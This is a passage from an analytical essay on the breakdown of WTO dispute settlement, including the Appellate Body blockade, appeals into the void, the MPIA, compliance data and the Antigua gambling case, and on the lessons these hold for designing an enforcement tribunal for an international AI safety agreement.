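The complaint about deadlines is the easiest to verify. The last appeal in the tuna dispute took about a year instead of the permitted 90 days. The Appellate Body at first asked the parties to agree to extensions, but it stopped in 2011. Its defenders point out that cases had become much larger and the blockade left fewer judges to hear them. That explains some of the delay, but the Appellate Body began missing deadlines well before the blockade. The practice of letting former members finish their cases dates from 1996, and the United States accepted it for many years.

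The United States often cites a 2016 dispute between Panama and Argentina over financial services as an example of the Appellate Body giving unnecessary opinions. The Appellate Body rejected the basis of the panel's main findings, which left little to decide, but then discussed other points of law at length. Defenders reply that Article 17.12 requires it to address every issue the parties raise on appeal. The American complaint still has some merit, because a tribunal can address an issue by saying that it no longer matters.

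The objection about domestic law rests on the rule that appeals cover only questions of law. The United States considers the meaning of a country's statute a question of fact, which only the panel should settle. But a tribunal can hardly judge whether a statute breaks an agreement without deciding what the statute requires. The judges in the tuna dispute, for example, could not have classified the label without interpreting American law. An AI tribunal would often face this problem, because states would carry out many commitments through laws like the EU's AI Act.

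Precedent is the hardest of the five. In 2008 the Appellate Body said that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" to depart from them. In USTR's *Statements by the United States* (2025), the United States again objected to this use of past interpretations. Under the WTO's founding agreement, only the members can adopt an interpretation that binds them all. The argument for precedent is that governments and companies need to know what the rules require, and that similar cases should end in similar ways. Consistency also seems to help governments settle. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026), a study of disputes against the great powers, cites research finding that earlier rulings make early settlement of later disputes significantly more likely. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels still follow the Appellate Body's reasoning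 years after it stopped work, which suggests that they consider it useful even when no higher court can correct them.

In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have met most of the procedural complaints. It reaffirmed the 90-day limit on appeals, restricted what former Appellate Body members could do and stated that rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected the draft, saying that WTO members first had to understand why the judges had felt free to ignore the existing limits, since the new text would largely repeat them.

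Comerma notes that scholars disagree about the underlying cause. Some blame the judges' overreach, some blame weak governance at the WTO, and others think the political bargain behind world trade has worn away. The cause matters for anyone designing another tribunal, because a narrower mandate would help against overreach and better appointment rules would help against weak governance, but neither would do much if a major power no longer wanted binding rules. Recent American statements fit the third explanation. In December 2025 the United States argued that equal treatment of all trading partners, the WTO's most basic principle, was unsuited to the present era. In April 2026 it questioned whether a reformed dispute system was possible at all. Its earlier complaints about deadlines and zeroing were sincere enough, but meeting them now would probably not end the blockade.

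### Appealing into the void

Under Article 16.4 of the dispute rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report until any appeal is complete. The drafters assumed that somebody would hear the appeal. Now that nobody can, a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by filing an appeal, known as an appeal into the void. The winner then has no binding ruling to enforce, so there is no deadline for compliance and no right to retaliate.

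Indonesia did this in a dispute over nickel, a metal used in stainless steel and batteries. It had banned exports of nickel ore in January 2020 and required companies to process the ore at home, because it wanted smelters and factories as well as mines. The EU complained, and in November 2022 a panel found that both measures broke WTO rules. Indonesia appealed eight days later. The EU offered to let arbitrators hear the appeal instead, but Indonesia refused, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026). More than three years after the panel ruled, the EU was still waiting for the appeal to be heard.

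By April 2025 governments had appealed 32 panel rulings to an Appellate Body that could not hear them, according to WTO figures in the online encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*. The United States was the defendant in 11 of those disputes and the complainant in two. Governments have since appealed at least two more rulings, bringing the total to at least 34. The EU and Indonesia both appealed a ruling on steel duties in November 2025, and the United States appealed one on clean-energy tax credits in February 2026.

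The tax credit case shows how the lack of a working Appellate Body affects a dispute before the ruling as well as after it. The Inflation Reduction Act gave larger credits to American energy projects that used enough American steel and components, and China complained. The United States did not deny breaking the rules and argued only that the credits protected public morals, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The panel rejected this defence in January 2026, partly because American officials had always presented the credits as economic policy. It recommended that the United States withdraw them by 1 October (ARY News, *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*).

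Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, thought that an environmental defence would have been more plausible. Naidu infers that a government which can escape any ruling has little reason to argue its case well. In an AI dispute, such a government would also have little reason to give the panel its evaluation results, which would make the panel's findings less reliable. At the February 2026 meeting where members discussed the appeal, the United States also blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to revive the Appellate Body. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, called it contradictory to appeal to the body while blocking its revival.

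The EU's steel appeal is more awkward for those who want to save the system, because the EU has done more than anyone to promote an alternative. It says it repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration, but when Indonesia did not agree, the EU appealed into the void too. Brazil has proposed that members make a "political commitment to refrain from appealing into the void". This commitment would be hard to keep, because each government would have to give up the option before it knew whether its opponents would do the same.

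Some governments have suspended rulings without appealing them. In April 2023 a panel ruled for Taiwan in a dispute over India's tariffs on technology products. The two sides have repeatedly asked WTO members to delay considering the report while they negotiate, and by April 2026 members had agreed to eight such requests and a further delay until 27 October, according to the Third World Network. China and Türkiye have made a similar arrangement over a July 2026 ruling on electric vehicles. India can still appeal into the void if the talks fail, which weakens Taiwan's position, but the ruling at least gives the negotiators a starting point. Rulings often served this purpose before 1995, under a system that *Multilateralism’s Fragmentation* describes as producing something like an expert report to assist negotiations.

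### Appeals by arbitration

Article 25 of the dispute rules lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration under a procedure they choose. In March 2020, 16 members, counting the EU as one, agreed to use such arbitration for appeals, according to WTO Plurilaterals. Under their agreement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), each participant promises in advance to accept arbitration if a dispute with another participant reaches the appeal stage.

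A party that wants to appeal first asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before its report is due to go to all WTO members. This keeps the case out of the ordinary procedure, where an appeal would stall because the Appellate Body has no members. Three arbitrators, chosen at random from a standing pool of ten, then have 90 days to give their award. The parties have already agreed to be bound by it, so other WTO members do not vote on it and cannot block it. The usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply afterwards.

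The founders copied most of the Appellate Body's procedure but took some of the American criticism seriously. The arbitrators may decide only the issues necessary to resolve the dispute. They can limit the length of submissions and hearings and suggest that the parties drop some claims to save time. They need the parties' consent to go beyond 90 days.

The participants still appoint arbitrators by consensus, so in theory one of them could block new appointments, but so far they have agreed. In June 2025 they drew the names of five of the ten arbitrators at random and filled those places, reappointing one of the five, according to *MPIA Update* (2025). The size of the pool also offers some protection, because it could still form a bench of three after losing seven members.

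Membership has grown considerably. In March 2026, ministers listed 34 participants in the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), again counting the EU as one. They included China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Australia. Cambodia joined in September, bringing the total to 62 WTO members if each EU country is counted separately. Together they account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye and Russia have not joined.

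The first award under the arrangement came in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The arbitrators took less than 90 days and upheld most of the panel's findings in favour of the EU. A few months earlier, the EU and Türkiye had used Article 25 for an appeal over medicines, under an agreement they made for that case alone. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines both awards and warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

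The second award, in July 2025, changed the result more. It concerned patents that a company must use to make a phone compatible with standards such as 4G or 5G. From 2020, Chinese courts had ordered owners of such patents not to pursue related lawsuits in other countries, and threatened them with large daily fines. The EU argued that this stopped European companies from defending European patents in European courts. The panel accepted that China had a policy of issuing these orders but rejected most of the EU's case against it. The arbitrators reversed the panel on the central question, holding that a WTO member must not undermine the patent protection that other members provide in their own territories. They gave China 90 days to comply.

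China had agreed to this procedure five years earlier, without knowing which cases it would lose. This is encouraging for AI because it shows a major power will sometimes accept binding review of its courts' orders in a strategically important industry. The appeal also met its 90-day limit, but the whole case took nearly three and a half years from the EU's complaint in February 2022.

### Whether governments behave differently

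Governments still bring disputes to the WTO. They started 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). They started nearly 40 in 2018, but the first Trump administration's tariffs made that year unusual.

Comerma counted the complaints that members brought against four major powers from 1995 to September 2025. The most recent periods cover the years before and after the Appellate Body stopped work:

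| Defendant | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 | 2021–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 32 | 9 |
| European Union | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| China | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Russia | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Complaints against the United States fell by more than two thirds, while those against the EU doubled. One possible reason is that a complaint against the EU can still lead to a binding ruling if the complainant has joined the interim arrangement, whereas the United States can block any ruling against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. There are too few complaints to prove this. The wave of complaints against American tariffs in 2018 also explains much of the fall, and the EU adopted several new laws after 2020 that its trading partners disliked.

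Comerma also found that about half of all complaints against the United States, the EU and China had ended in some form of resolution. Disputes often end without a final judgment, and the figure counts withdrawn complaints as resolved. For that reason, and because it covers three decades, it cannot show whether the collapse made governments less willing to comply.

There are some signs that the prospect of a binding ruling influences members of the arrangement. Australia and China both belong to it, so when Australia challenged Chinese duties on barley and wine, China could not count on blocking a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. China removed the barley duties in 2023, shortly before the panel's ruling was due, and the wine duties in 2024. Relations between the two countries were improving at the time, so China might have removed the duties anyway.

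The arrangement has had much less effect on countries outside it. None of the governments best known for appealing into the void has joined. The most hopeful sign is a June 2026 agreement between the EU and Indonesia to allow arbitration of any appeal in a palm oil dispute, even though Indonesia remains outside the arrangement (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026)). The arrangement seems to work well for governments that already wanted binding rulings, and it gives them a ready-made procedure to offer others. But it has no way to bring in a government that would rather be free to ignore rulings against it. An AI version with the same gap would miss the most important disputes, because the most advanced AI developers are in the United States.

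### Reform talks after Yaoundé

In 2022 ministers promised to have a fully working dispute system by 2024. An informal group of officials produced a long draft, but its coordinator, Marco Molina of Guatemala, lost his post in February 2024. New talks replaced the informal ones but missed the deadline. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026), negotiators reportedly moved closer only on helping developing countries use the system, and differences remain on that too.

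The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 spent a day on WTO reform without any meaningful outcome. Work has since continued in Geneva on decision-making, development, fair competition (the "level playing field") and foundational issues such as non-discrimination. The WTO's account (2026) of a session on 23 October shows that members welcomed progress but spent much of the discussion on how to organise further discussion. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that a General Council meeting that month also ended without decisions. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) quotes an expert who read the October reports and called them "soul destroying". Members now hope for some kind of result at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

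Members discuss dispute settlement separately from the four subjects, in talks that restarted only in June 2026, as Kanth (2026) reported in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*. The talks are at a very early stage. In September members agreed that they needed to relearn the system's history and review the earlier talks. A session on 27 October covered alternatives to litigation and the idea of making panel reports final, and one on 24 November covered access for poorer countries. The United States warned the chair against any future report that summarised members' views, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

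The EU repeated in EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) that it still wants a binding, two-tier system with independent judges. Members who want the Appellate Body back say it should operate while they negotiate reforms. The United States says this would restore the conditions it objected to. Both sides have good tactical reasons, since the United States would lose its leverage if the Appellate Body returned before reform, and the other members would otherwise be negotiating with no assurance that the blockade would ever end.

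### Tariffs in place of rulings

The United States increasingly acts on its own judgment. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice, decide that it is unfair and impose tariffs in response, so the same government makes the complaint, rules on it and enforces the ruling.

The EU challenged Section 301 itself in the late 1990s under Article 23, the WTO's ban on unilateral findings of a breach. A panel let the law stand in a report that members adopted in January 2000, largely because the United States had committed to using it consistently with WTO rulings. In 2018 the first Trump administration used Section 301 to put tariffs on Chinese goods without waiting for a ruling. A panel found in September 2020 that these tariffs broke WTO rules. The US government called the WTO "completely inadequate" for dealing with China (Space War, *WTO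 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations*, 2020) and appealed to the defunct Appellate Body the next month. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, counts this and the tax credit case as the two rulings that China has won against the United States since trade tensions rose in 2018.

Brazil is now trying the same route. After two Section 301 investigations, the United States imposed an extra duty of 25% on Brazilian goods and another of 12.5% that it linked to forced labour, both with exemptions. Consultations in September 2026 failed, and on 24 November Brazil asked for a panel. The United States objected, which only delays the panel until Brazil asks again. But unlike Brazil, the United States does not belong to the interim arrangement, so it could block a ruling against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

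A temporary measure can also end before its review is complete. In February 2026 the United States imposed a 10% surcharge on almost all imports, citing a rule for countries with balance-of-payments problems. It removed the surcharge on 24 July, after importers had paid it for five months. The WTO (2026) reports that a committee was still examining the surcharge then and ended its consultations in October only because nothing was left to examine. A government could likewise exempt one AI model from testing and restore the requirement before a tribunal ruled.

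Other governments have prepared for disputes that end without a binding ruling. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent appeals into the void and refuses arbitration, and in 2023 it consulted companies about using this power over Indonesian nickel. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. Both laws are more restrained than Section 301 because they require a ruling from independent panelists before the government can retaliate. But WTO members have not authorised this kind of retaliation, and the other side could treat it as a new violation and retaliate in turn.

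An AI agreement without a working tribunal could end up in the same position. A government that suspected a rival of skipping evaluations would investigate through its own intelligence services, reach its own conclusion and cut off the rival's access to chips or markets. The government might well be right, but other countries would struggle to tell whether it was responding to a safety problem or trying to hold back a competitor.

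### Appointing judges to an AI tribunal

The United States and China would probably want a veto over who judges them. Choosing judges by consensus gives every member a veto, and any of them can use it to keep a seat vacant and stop cases that have nothing to do with the candidate. The WTO's rule for panels is a better model. An AI agreement could give members 60 days to choose a judge by consensus. If they failed, a neutral official, such as the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, could choose from the names members had put forward. Each government could strike out a few names, so that neither the United States nor China faced a judge it considered hostile.

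A serious argument for keeping the veto is that it may stop states from leaving. The United States has stayed in the WTO, perhaps partly because it could disable the Appellate Body, the part it disliked most. Without that option it might have left, and other members would have lost the committees and the panels as well. A state without a veto can still withdraw or openly defy a ruling, but it then has to explain itself, whereas a state that blocks appointments can weaken a tribunal for years with few consequences. Instead of a veto, an AI agreement could let a state leave the tribunal after a year's notice while remaining bound by its other commitments and by any case already under way.

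Judges could also stay in office until their successors are appointed. The treaty would have to allow this explicitly, since the United States objected when the Appellate Body adopted even a limited version of the practice on its own authority. The rule would also need a time limit, because otherwise a government that liked the current judges could keep them in place by blocking new appointments.

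### When an appeal should suspend a ruling

The blockade would have achieved much less if WTO rulings took effect whenever an appeal was not decided by a deadline. An AI agreement could make the first ruling final unless the appeal judges change it within, say, 45 days. A state that disabled the appeal tribunal would then lose its chance to appeal. This rule resembles the proposal to make panel reports final and has the same weakness, since a government determined to avoid judgment might block the first level instead. That risk is another reason to have a neutral official make appointments when members cannot.

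Whether a ruling applies during those 45 days should depend on what it orders. Suppose the tribunal finds that a developer skipped a required test of whether its model could help people make biological weapons. If an appeal suspended the ruling, the developer could release the model in the meantime, and no later judgment could recall weights that people had already downloaded. The order to test should therefore apply at once. If the tribunal finds that a government restricted a safe model without good reason, a short delay costs the developer money that the government could repay, so an appeal could reasonably suspend the ruling. Governments would also need to guard against rivals bringing weak complaints just to delay a release. The tribunal could require some evidence of a breach before issuing an immediate order, and make the complainant pay for the delay if the complaint was baseless.

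### Correcting a ruling that members think is wrong

The American argument is strongest here. In theory, three quarters of WTO members can overrule the judges' reading of an agreement by adopting a binding interpretation. They have never done so, because they prefer to act by consensus, and the government that won the case will rarely agree to undo its victory. A government that believed the judges had made a mistake had no realistic way to get it corrected, and the United States eventually attacked the tribunal itself.

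An AI agreement should make it difficult but possible for members to correct how judges interpret it. After a ruling, members could adopt a different interpretation for future cases by a three-quarters vote that included most of the states with leading AI developers. The decision in the original case would stand, so the loser could not use the vote to escape it. The states with the largest AI industries might still vote to weaken a rule they found inconvenient. That would be harder to do quietly if members had to publish their reasons, along with advice from independent scientists on how the change would affect safety. Technical requirements should also expire every year or two unless members renew them, so that judges would less often have to stretch outdated provisions to cover new kinds of model.

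### One level or two

An appeal stage lengthens disputes and adds a second set of seats that a government can leave empty. Some governments have decided that they can do without one. In 2019, months before the Appellate Body collapsed, Indonesia and Viet Nam agreed not to appeal a compliance panel's ruling in a steel dispute if the Body had too few members to hear an appeal. They wanted the panel's ruling to be final rather than leave the dispute unresolved.

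The case for allowing appeals is that panels make important mistakes. The hormones panel relied on two experts whose independence was doubtful, and only the appeal corrected this. In the patent dispute between the EU and China, the appeal changed the result on the main question. A panel that misunderstood an AI evaluation could allow a dangerous model to be sold or keep a safe one off the market, and later panels might repeat its error.

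A narrow appeal would keep most of this benefit. The appeal judges could consider errors of law and challenges to an expert's independence, but would not repeat the technical assessment. If the panel had misread a test result, rerunning the test would usually be quicker than arguing about it before another set of judges.

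## The online gambling case and how often losing states comply

Even a binding ruling depends on the losing government to carry it out. By the usual estimate, about 80% of losing governments eventually do. The best-known exception is the online gambling case that Antigua and Barbuda, one of the WTO's smallest members, won against the United States in 2005. More than 21 years later, the two governments have not settled it.

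### Counting compliance

Early accounts of compliance were favourable. *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (Wilson 2007) reviewed the first twelve years of WTO dispute settlement and concluded that losing members had nearly always promised to comply and had mostly done so. Wilson headed the WTO's legal affairs division at the time.

Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, estimated how often losing states comply. Between 1995 and 2015, judges found at least one violation in 141 disputes. Reich counted a loser as non-compliant if the winner asked for permission to retaliate, assuming that a dissatisfied winner would eventually do so, but did not check whether each loser had changed its policy. Winners asked for permission in 27 of the 141 disputes, which gives a compliance rate of about 81%. Several governments often win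 the same case, and counting winners instead of disputes gives 80%.

Losers complied much less often in the cases where the two sides disagreed about compliance. Compliance panels issued 36 reports up to 2016, and only three losers had complied fully. A high failure rate is expected, because a winner usually asks for a compliance panel only when it thinks the correction is inadequate. But in 21 of the other 33 cases the winner then requested retaliation, so the loser had not satisfied it even after a second ruling. Reich infers that many of these governments understood the first ruling well enough but were unwilling, or politically unable, to carry it out.

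### Why the figures are uncertain

A government can change the text of a law without changing much in practice. In the tuna dispute, for example, the United States rewrote its rule in 2013 and lost again. A researcher who relied on official announcements would have counted the rewrite as compliance.

Governments also comply in part. In April 2026 the United States told WTO members that it had corrected how it calculated certain duties on Japanese steel, but it was still filing status reports on the rest of a ruling from 2001. The latest was the 269th addendum, according to USTR. According to EEAS, the EU was still asking in June for a solution to a copyright case it won against the United States in 2000, and the EU's own approvals of biotech products were on the same agenda.

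Studies also differ on whether timing counts. Davey (2005), in *Implementation in WTO Dispute Settlement*, treats prompt action as part of the test, while Reich's method ignores speed unless the winner loses patience and files a request. A government that gives way even a week after that request still counts as non-compliant. Settlements are even harder to classify. The EU settled the beef dispute by admitting more hormone-free beef while keeping its ban, which satisfied the winners without meeting their original demand.

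Compliance rates exclude cases that governments decided not to bring. Reich argues that a member known for delay makes litigation more expensive for everyone else, so some governments accept a poor compromise instead. Others may win and then never ask to retaliate, for diplomatic reasons. The 80% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often losers eventually satisfy a winner that thought the case worth fighting, but it probably overstates how often governments obey the rules when obeying is hard.

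### Who complies least

Most of the requests to retaliate were against the United States. The table uses Reich's counts for 1995–2015, and its third row is the total minus the first two rows.

| Losing member | Governments that won against it | Requests to retaliate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 26 | 35% |
| Developing countries, including China | 52 | 1 | 2% |
| EU and other rich members | 65 | 11 | 17% |
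| All members | 192 | 38 | 20% |

The American total is somewhat inflated because eight of the 26 requests concerned a single law, the Byrd Amendment, under which the US government paid the money from anti-dumping duties to the companies that had asked for the duties. By the case numbers in Reich's list, 17 of the 26 requests concerned American measures against dumped or subsidised imports, the area in which the United States most often accuses the Appellate Body of inventing rules. Many of these measures were Acts of Congress, which a president cannot repeal.

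In the first ten years, states that lost other disputes about goods and intellectual property usually withdrew the measure on time. The EU's banana regime was one of the few major exceptions. Governments also tended to withdraw emergency tariffs on time, but by then the tariffs had often been in force for most of their intended life.

Developing countries' good record has at least two possible explanations. They may take the rules more seriously, or they may depend so much on trade with the winner that the winner never needs to formally request retaliation. Their record has worsened since the period Reich studied. Between 2016 and 2020, winners asked to retaliate against India, Indonesia, Thailand and China, which until then had faced no such request.

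Nobody has a good compliance rate for the years since 2019. Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* adds new compliance data, but its 25-year coverage ends at about the time the Appellate Body stopped working. A newer figure could also mislead, because a government that appeals to the defunct body has no binding ruling to obey, and its case would drop out of the calculation. The rate could rise simply because the governments least willing to comply had blocked the rulings against them.

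When a ruling does become binding, countries still argue over whether the losing side has complied. Early in 2026 Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate against the EU over its rules on palm oil in biofuels. The EU objected and said it had adopted amendments to comply, according to its *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE REGULAR DSB MEETING* (2026).

### Antigua's complaint

Antigua and Barbuda had about 69,500 people in 2007. In the late 1990s it used its good internet connections to build a gambling industry, which became its second-largest employer, after tourism. *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009) reports that 93 licensed firms employed 1,900 people there in 2001.

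Many of their customers were American, and in 1998 US prosecutors began charging the operators. Jay Cohen, an American who ran a betting site from Antigua, returned home to fight the charges and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. Mark Mendel, a Texas lawyer, heard about the case, read the WTO's services agreement and concluded that the prosecutions might violate it. Antigua hired him and brought a complaint in March 2003.

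The outcome depended on a list of commitments the United States had drawn up in 1994, before the first internet casino opened. In it, the United States promised to open "other recreational services (except sporting)" to foreign suppliers and did not exclude gambling. American officials said they had never meant to include gambling. The panel expressed some sympathy but held that a commitment's meaning comes from its text and the parties' shared intent, and that one side's private expectations could not change it. An AI agreement would face the same problem whenever developers built something its drafters had not imagined.

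In April 2005 the Appellate Body upheld the finding that the United States had opened its gambling market. It also accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, which would normally have excused them. The defence failed only because another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races. As in the tuna dispute, the United States lost because it had not acted consistently on its own concern.

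The United States could have complied by opening remote betting on horses to foreign firms or by closing it to American ones. An arbitrator gave it until 3 April 2006. It did neither and reported that its existing laws complied. A compliance panel rejected that claim in March 2007.

The United States then tried to remove the commitment. The services agreement allows this if the government compensates affected members, usually by opening other sectors. The United States reached agreements with Australia, Canada, the EU and Japan covering services such as warehousing and technical testing. USTR's *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007) argued that the dispute with Antigua would be moot once the process was complete. But the United States never settled with Antigua, and USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the case as pending.

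### From $3.4 billion to $21 million

In June 2007 Antigua asked to suspend $3.443 billion a year in obligations to the United States, more than three times the size of its economy. The United States replied that the real harm was at most $500,000 a year, according to USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007).

The arbitrators had to estimate what Antigua would have earned if the United States had complied. They assumed the United States would have opened only horse-race betting, since that was where its defence had failed. They used two methods to estimate the fall in Antigua's total online gambling revenue after 2001, which gave $304 million and $196 million a year. Antigua had also been losing business to competitors elsewhere in the region, so they reduced these figures to $164 million and $128 million. Horse racing accounted for about 11% of gambling, which left $18 million and $14 million.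 Allowing for growth raised these to $23 million and $18 million. The arbitrators averaged the two and rounded up to $21 million a year.

The largest reduction therefore came from an assumption about how the United States would have complied. If the arbitrators had assumed it would open its whole online gambling market, the same method would have produced an award about nine times as large.

The arbitrators also decided whether Antigua could retaliate outside services. They asked only whether Antigua had considered the facts objectively and could plausibly have concluded that retaliation in services would not work and that the case was serious enough to justify retaliating elsewhere. They found that Antigua met this test and allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights instead, up to the same limit. WTO members gave formal permission in January 2013 (IP-Watch, 2013).

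Antigua has hardly used it. IP-Watch (2014) reported that Antigua feared recrimination. By 2017 Antigua was claiming about $200 million, and the United States had offered about $2 million, according to IP-Watch (2017). In 2018 the US ambassador to the WTO, Dennis Shea, complained of Antigua's "extreme demands" and said the rules did not provide for monetary payments. In December 2023 the United States again said it was willing to settle, while China, India and groups of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries urged it to do so, according to Antigua News' *Antigua and Barbuda Urges Swift Resolution as 20-Year WTO Dispute with US* (2023). An Antiguan official later predicted that a settlement would take almost "another generation", quoted in Caribbean National Weekly's *Antigua says no settlement in sight for longstanding dispute with the US*.

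Under the award, the United States legally owes Antigua nothing. The award set a ceiling on how much Antigua could retaliate each year, and an unused right to retaliate does not become a debt. Even so, the New York Amsterdam News reported in August 2026 that the debt had reached nearly $400 million, or about $21 million for each year since 2007. Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it for destroying its gaming* had earlier given an official estimate of $500 million.

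### Why a small country cannot retaliate with tariffs

A tariff is a tax on the importing country's own buyers. When a large economy imposes one, foreign sellers may cut their prices to keep the market, so they bear part of the cost. When a small economy does, sellers have little reason to cut prices because they can sell the same goods elsewhere, and the country's own buyers pay almost the whole tariff.

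Antigua made this argument to the WTO arbitrators. It said that American suppliers were the only source of nearly half the goods and services it imported. If it had stopped all trade with the United States, worth about $180 million a year, American exporters would have lost less than 0.02% of their sales. The $21 million came to about $300 per person in Antigua and about seven cents per person in the United States.

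Suspending intellectual property rights avoids some of this. If Antigua let local companies copy American films or software without paying, its consumers would save money and the losses would fall on industries with influence in Washington. But Antigua would need a new law, and by 2009 nobody had introduced one. It would also have to value what people copied to stay below the limit. Other members must still protect American rights, so Antigua could not lawfully sell the copies abroad. The United States called the idea government-authorised piracy and warned that it would drive away investors.

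The greater risk is that the United States could respond outside trade law. Tourism produces more than half of Antigua's income, and a third of the tourists come from the United States. In 2026 the two governments were arguing over visa restrictions and how many deportees Antigua would accept. The New York Amsterdam News links those disputes to matters other than the gambling case, but they show that a large country has many ways to put pressure on a small one.

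Brazil did much better with the same type of permission. It won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2010 it published lists of the goods it would tax and the intellectual property rights it might suspend. The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute. Brazil was a large enough market for the threat to worry American companies, but the United States was paying partly to keep subsidies that judges had found unlawful.

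### A breach that cost nothing

Antigua could not have recovered its past losses even if the United States had complied in 2006, because WTO remedies only look forward.

The clearest example is the emergency tariffs of up to 30% that President George W. Bush imposed on many steel products in March 2002, to last three years. The EU and seven other members complained and won. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings on 10 November 2003. The rules on emergency tariffs allowed the exporters to retaliate soon after the ruling became binding, and the EU was ready to impose tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods in mid-December. Its list included citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election.

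Bush withdrew the tariffs on 4 December, days before the retaliation would have begun. By Reich's method, this counts as quick compliance. But American steelmakers had received about twenty months of protection that the rules did not allow. Although the tariffs had raised prices for American manufacturers that used steel, the United States paid no compensation and incurred no penalty for the breach itself.

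The longer a case takes, the longer the losing state can break the rules without penalty. Reich found that disputes begun between 2007 and 2011 took an average of 28 months to produce a binding ruling, compared with 23 months in the late 1990s. A 2007 estimate put the average time from ruling to compliance at another 292 days. William Davey suspected that losing states fought over compliance so often because they wanted to extend the time without penalty, and Reich thinks the figures support him.

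### Why governments comply at all

An 80% compliance rate is surprising given those incentives. Trade lawyers disagree about whether losing states even have to comply. In 1996 Judith Bello, a former general counsel at USTR, argued that a loser could choose between changing its measure, offering compensation and accepting retaliation. John Jackson, one of the founders of the field, replied that a ruling creates a legal duty to comply and that compensation and retaliation are only temporary substitutes. Article 22.1 supports Jackson, since it prefers neither of them to full compliance. The difference would matter a great deal for AI, because on Bello's reading a rich state could pay for the right to leave a dangerous model untested.

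One explanation for compliance is the threat of retaliation. The steel and cotton cases fit this explanation, since the United States acted when credible threats were close. Chad Bown's research on earlier trade disputes also found that losing governments opened their markets more when the complainant was an important customer for their exports. Antigua's experience fits too, because the United States had nothing to fear from its retaliation. But most losing states comply long before anyone requests retaliation, so the threat would have to work mainly because governments anticipate it, which is hard to observe.

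Threatened tariffs may influence a losing government through its exporters. The government threatening them can target products from regions with influential politicians, and the affected companies then lobby for compliance. Other companies can lobby against it. In the gambling case, Congress could have complied by banning remote bets on horse racing, but off-track and online bets on the sport were worth $3 billion in 2005. Antigua had no comparable group of American companies on its side.

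A more general reason to comply is that a government that ignores rulings gives others an excuse to ignore the ones it wins. This should matter most to frequent complainants, but the United States has been among the most frequent and has the worst compliance record. Perhaps other governments depended too much on the American market to ignore the rulings it won.

Governments may comply to protect their reputation if they expect to need each other's trust in later negotiations. This motive is hard to separate from others, because a government that values its good name usually also fears losing exports. The gambling case suggests that concern for reputation alone puts little pressure on a powerful state. Dozens of governments have criticised the United States over the case for years, with little apparent harm to Washington.

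A less flattering explanation of the high rate comes from George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. Tariff cuts require more than that, as the lobbying against them shows. But the argument is a serious warning for AI, because if governments agreed only to evaluations that their developers already ran, they could report almost perfect compliance without making any model safer.

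### Measuring the harm from an untested model

The rule that retaliation must equal the harm would be very hard to apply to AI. In the gambling case, the arbitrators had revenue figures for a real industry, and the two sides' estimates of the harm still differed by a factor of nearly 7,000.

Suppose a developer releases a model without a required test for help with biological weapons. One expert thinks skipping the test added a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. Another puts the chance at one in 100, which raises the expected harm to $10 billion. No sales records could settle the disagreement. If nothing has gone wrong by the time of the hearing, the accused government will say the harm was zero.

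The harm would also be spread across all countries. A complaining country with 1% of the world's economy might be able to claim only 1% of the harm. Even under the higher estimate, that would be $100 million, far less than a leading developer could earn from an early release. Together, the countries would have suffered enough to justify a strong response, but each country's claim would be too small to support one. Some governments proposed collective retaliation in earlier talks on WTO reform, and the argument for it is stronger for AI than it was for trade.

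A penalty could instead depend on what the developer gained. Arbitrators could estimate the model's revenue from its release until the developer completed the missing test, and set the penalty somewhat above that. They would not need to agree on how likely a disaster was. This method would work badly for models that a developer used only internally or gave away, and a fixed penalty would be simpler for those.

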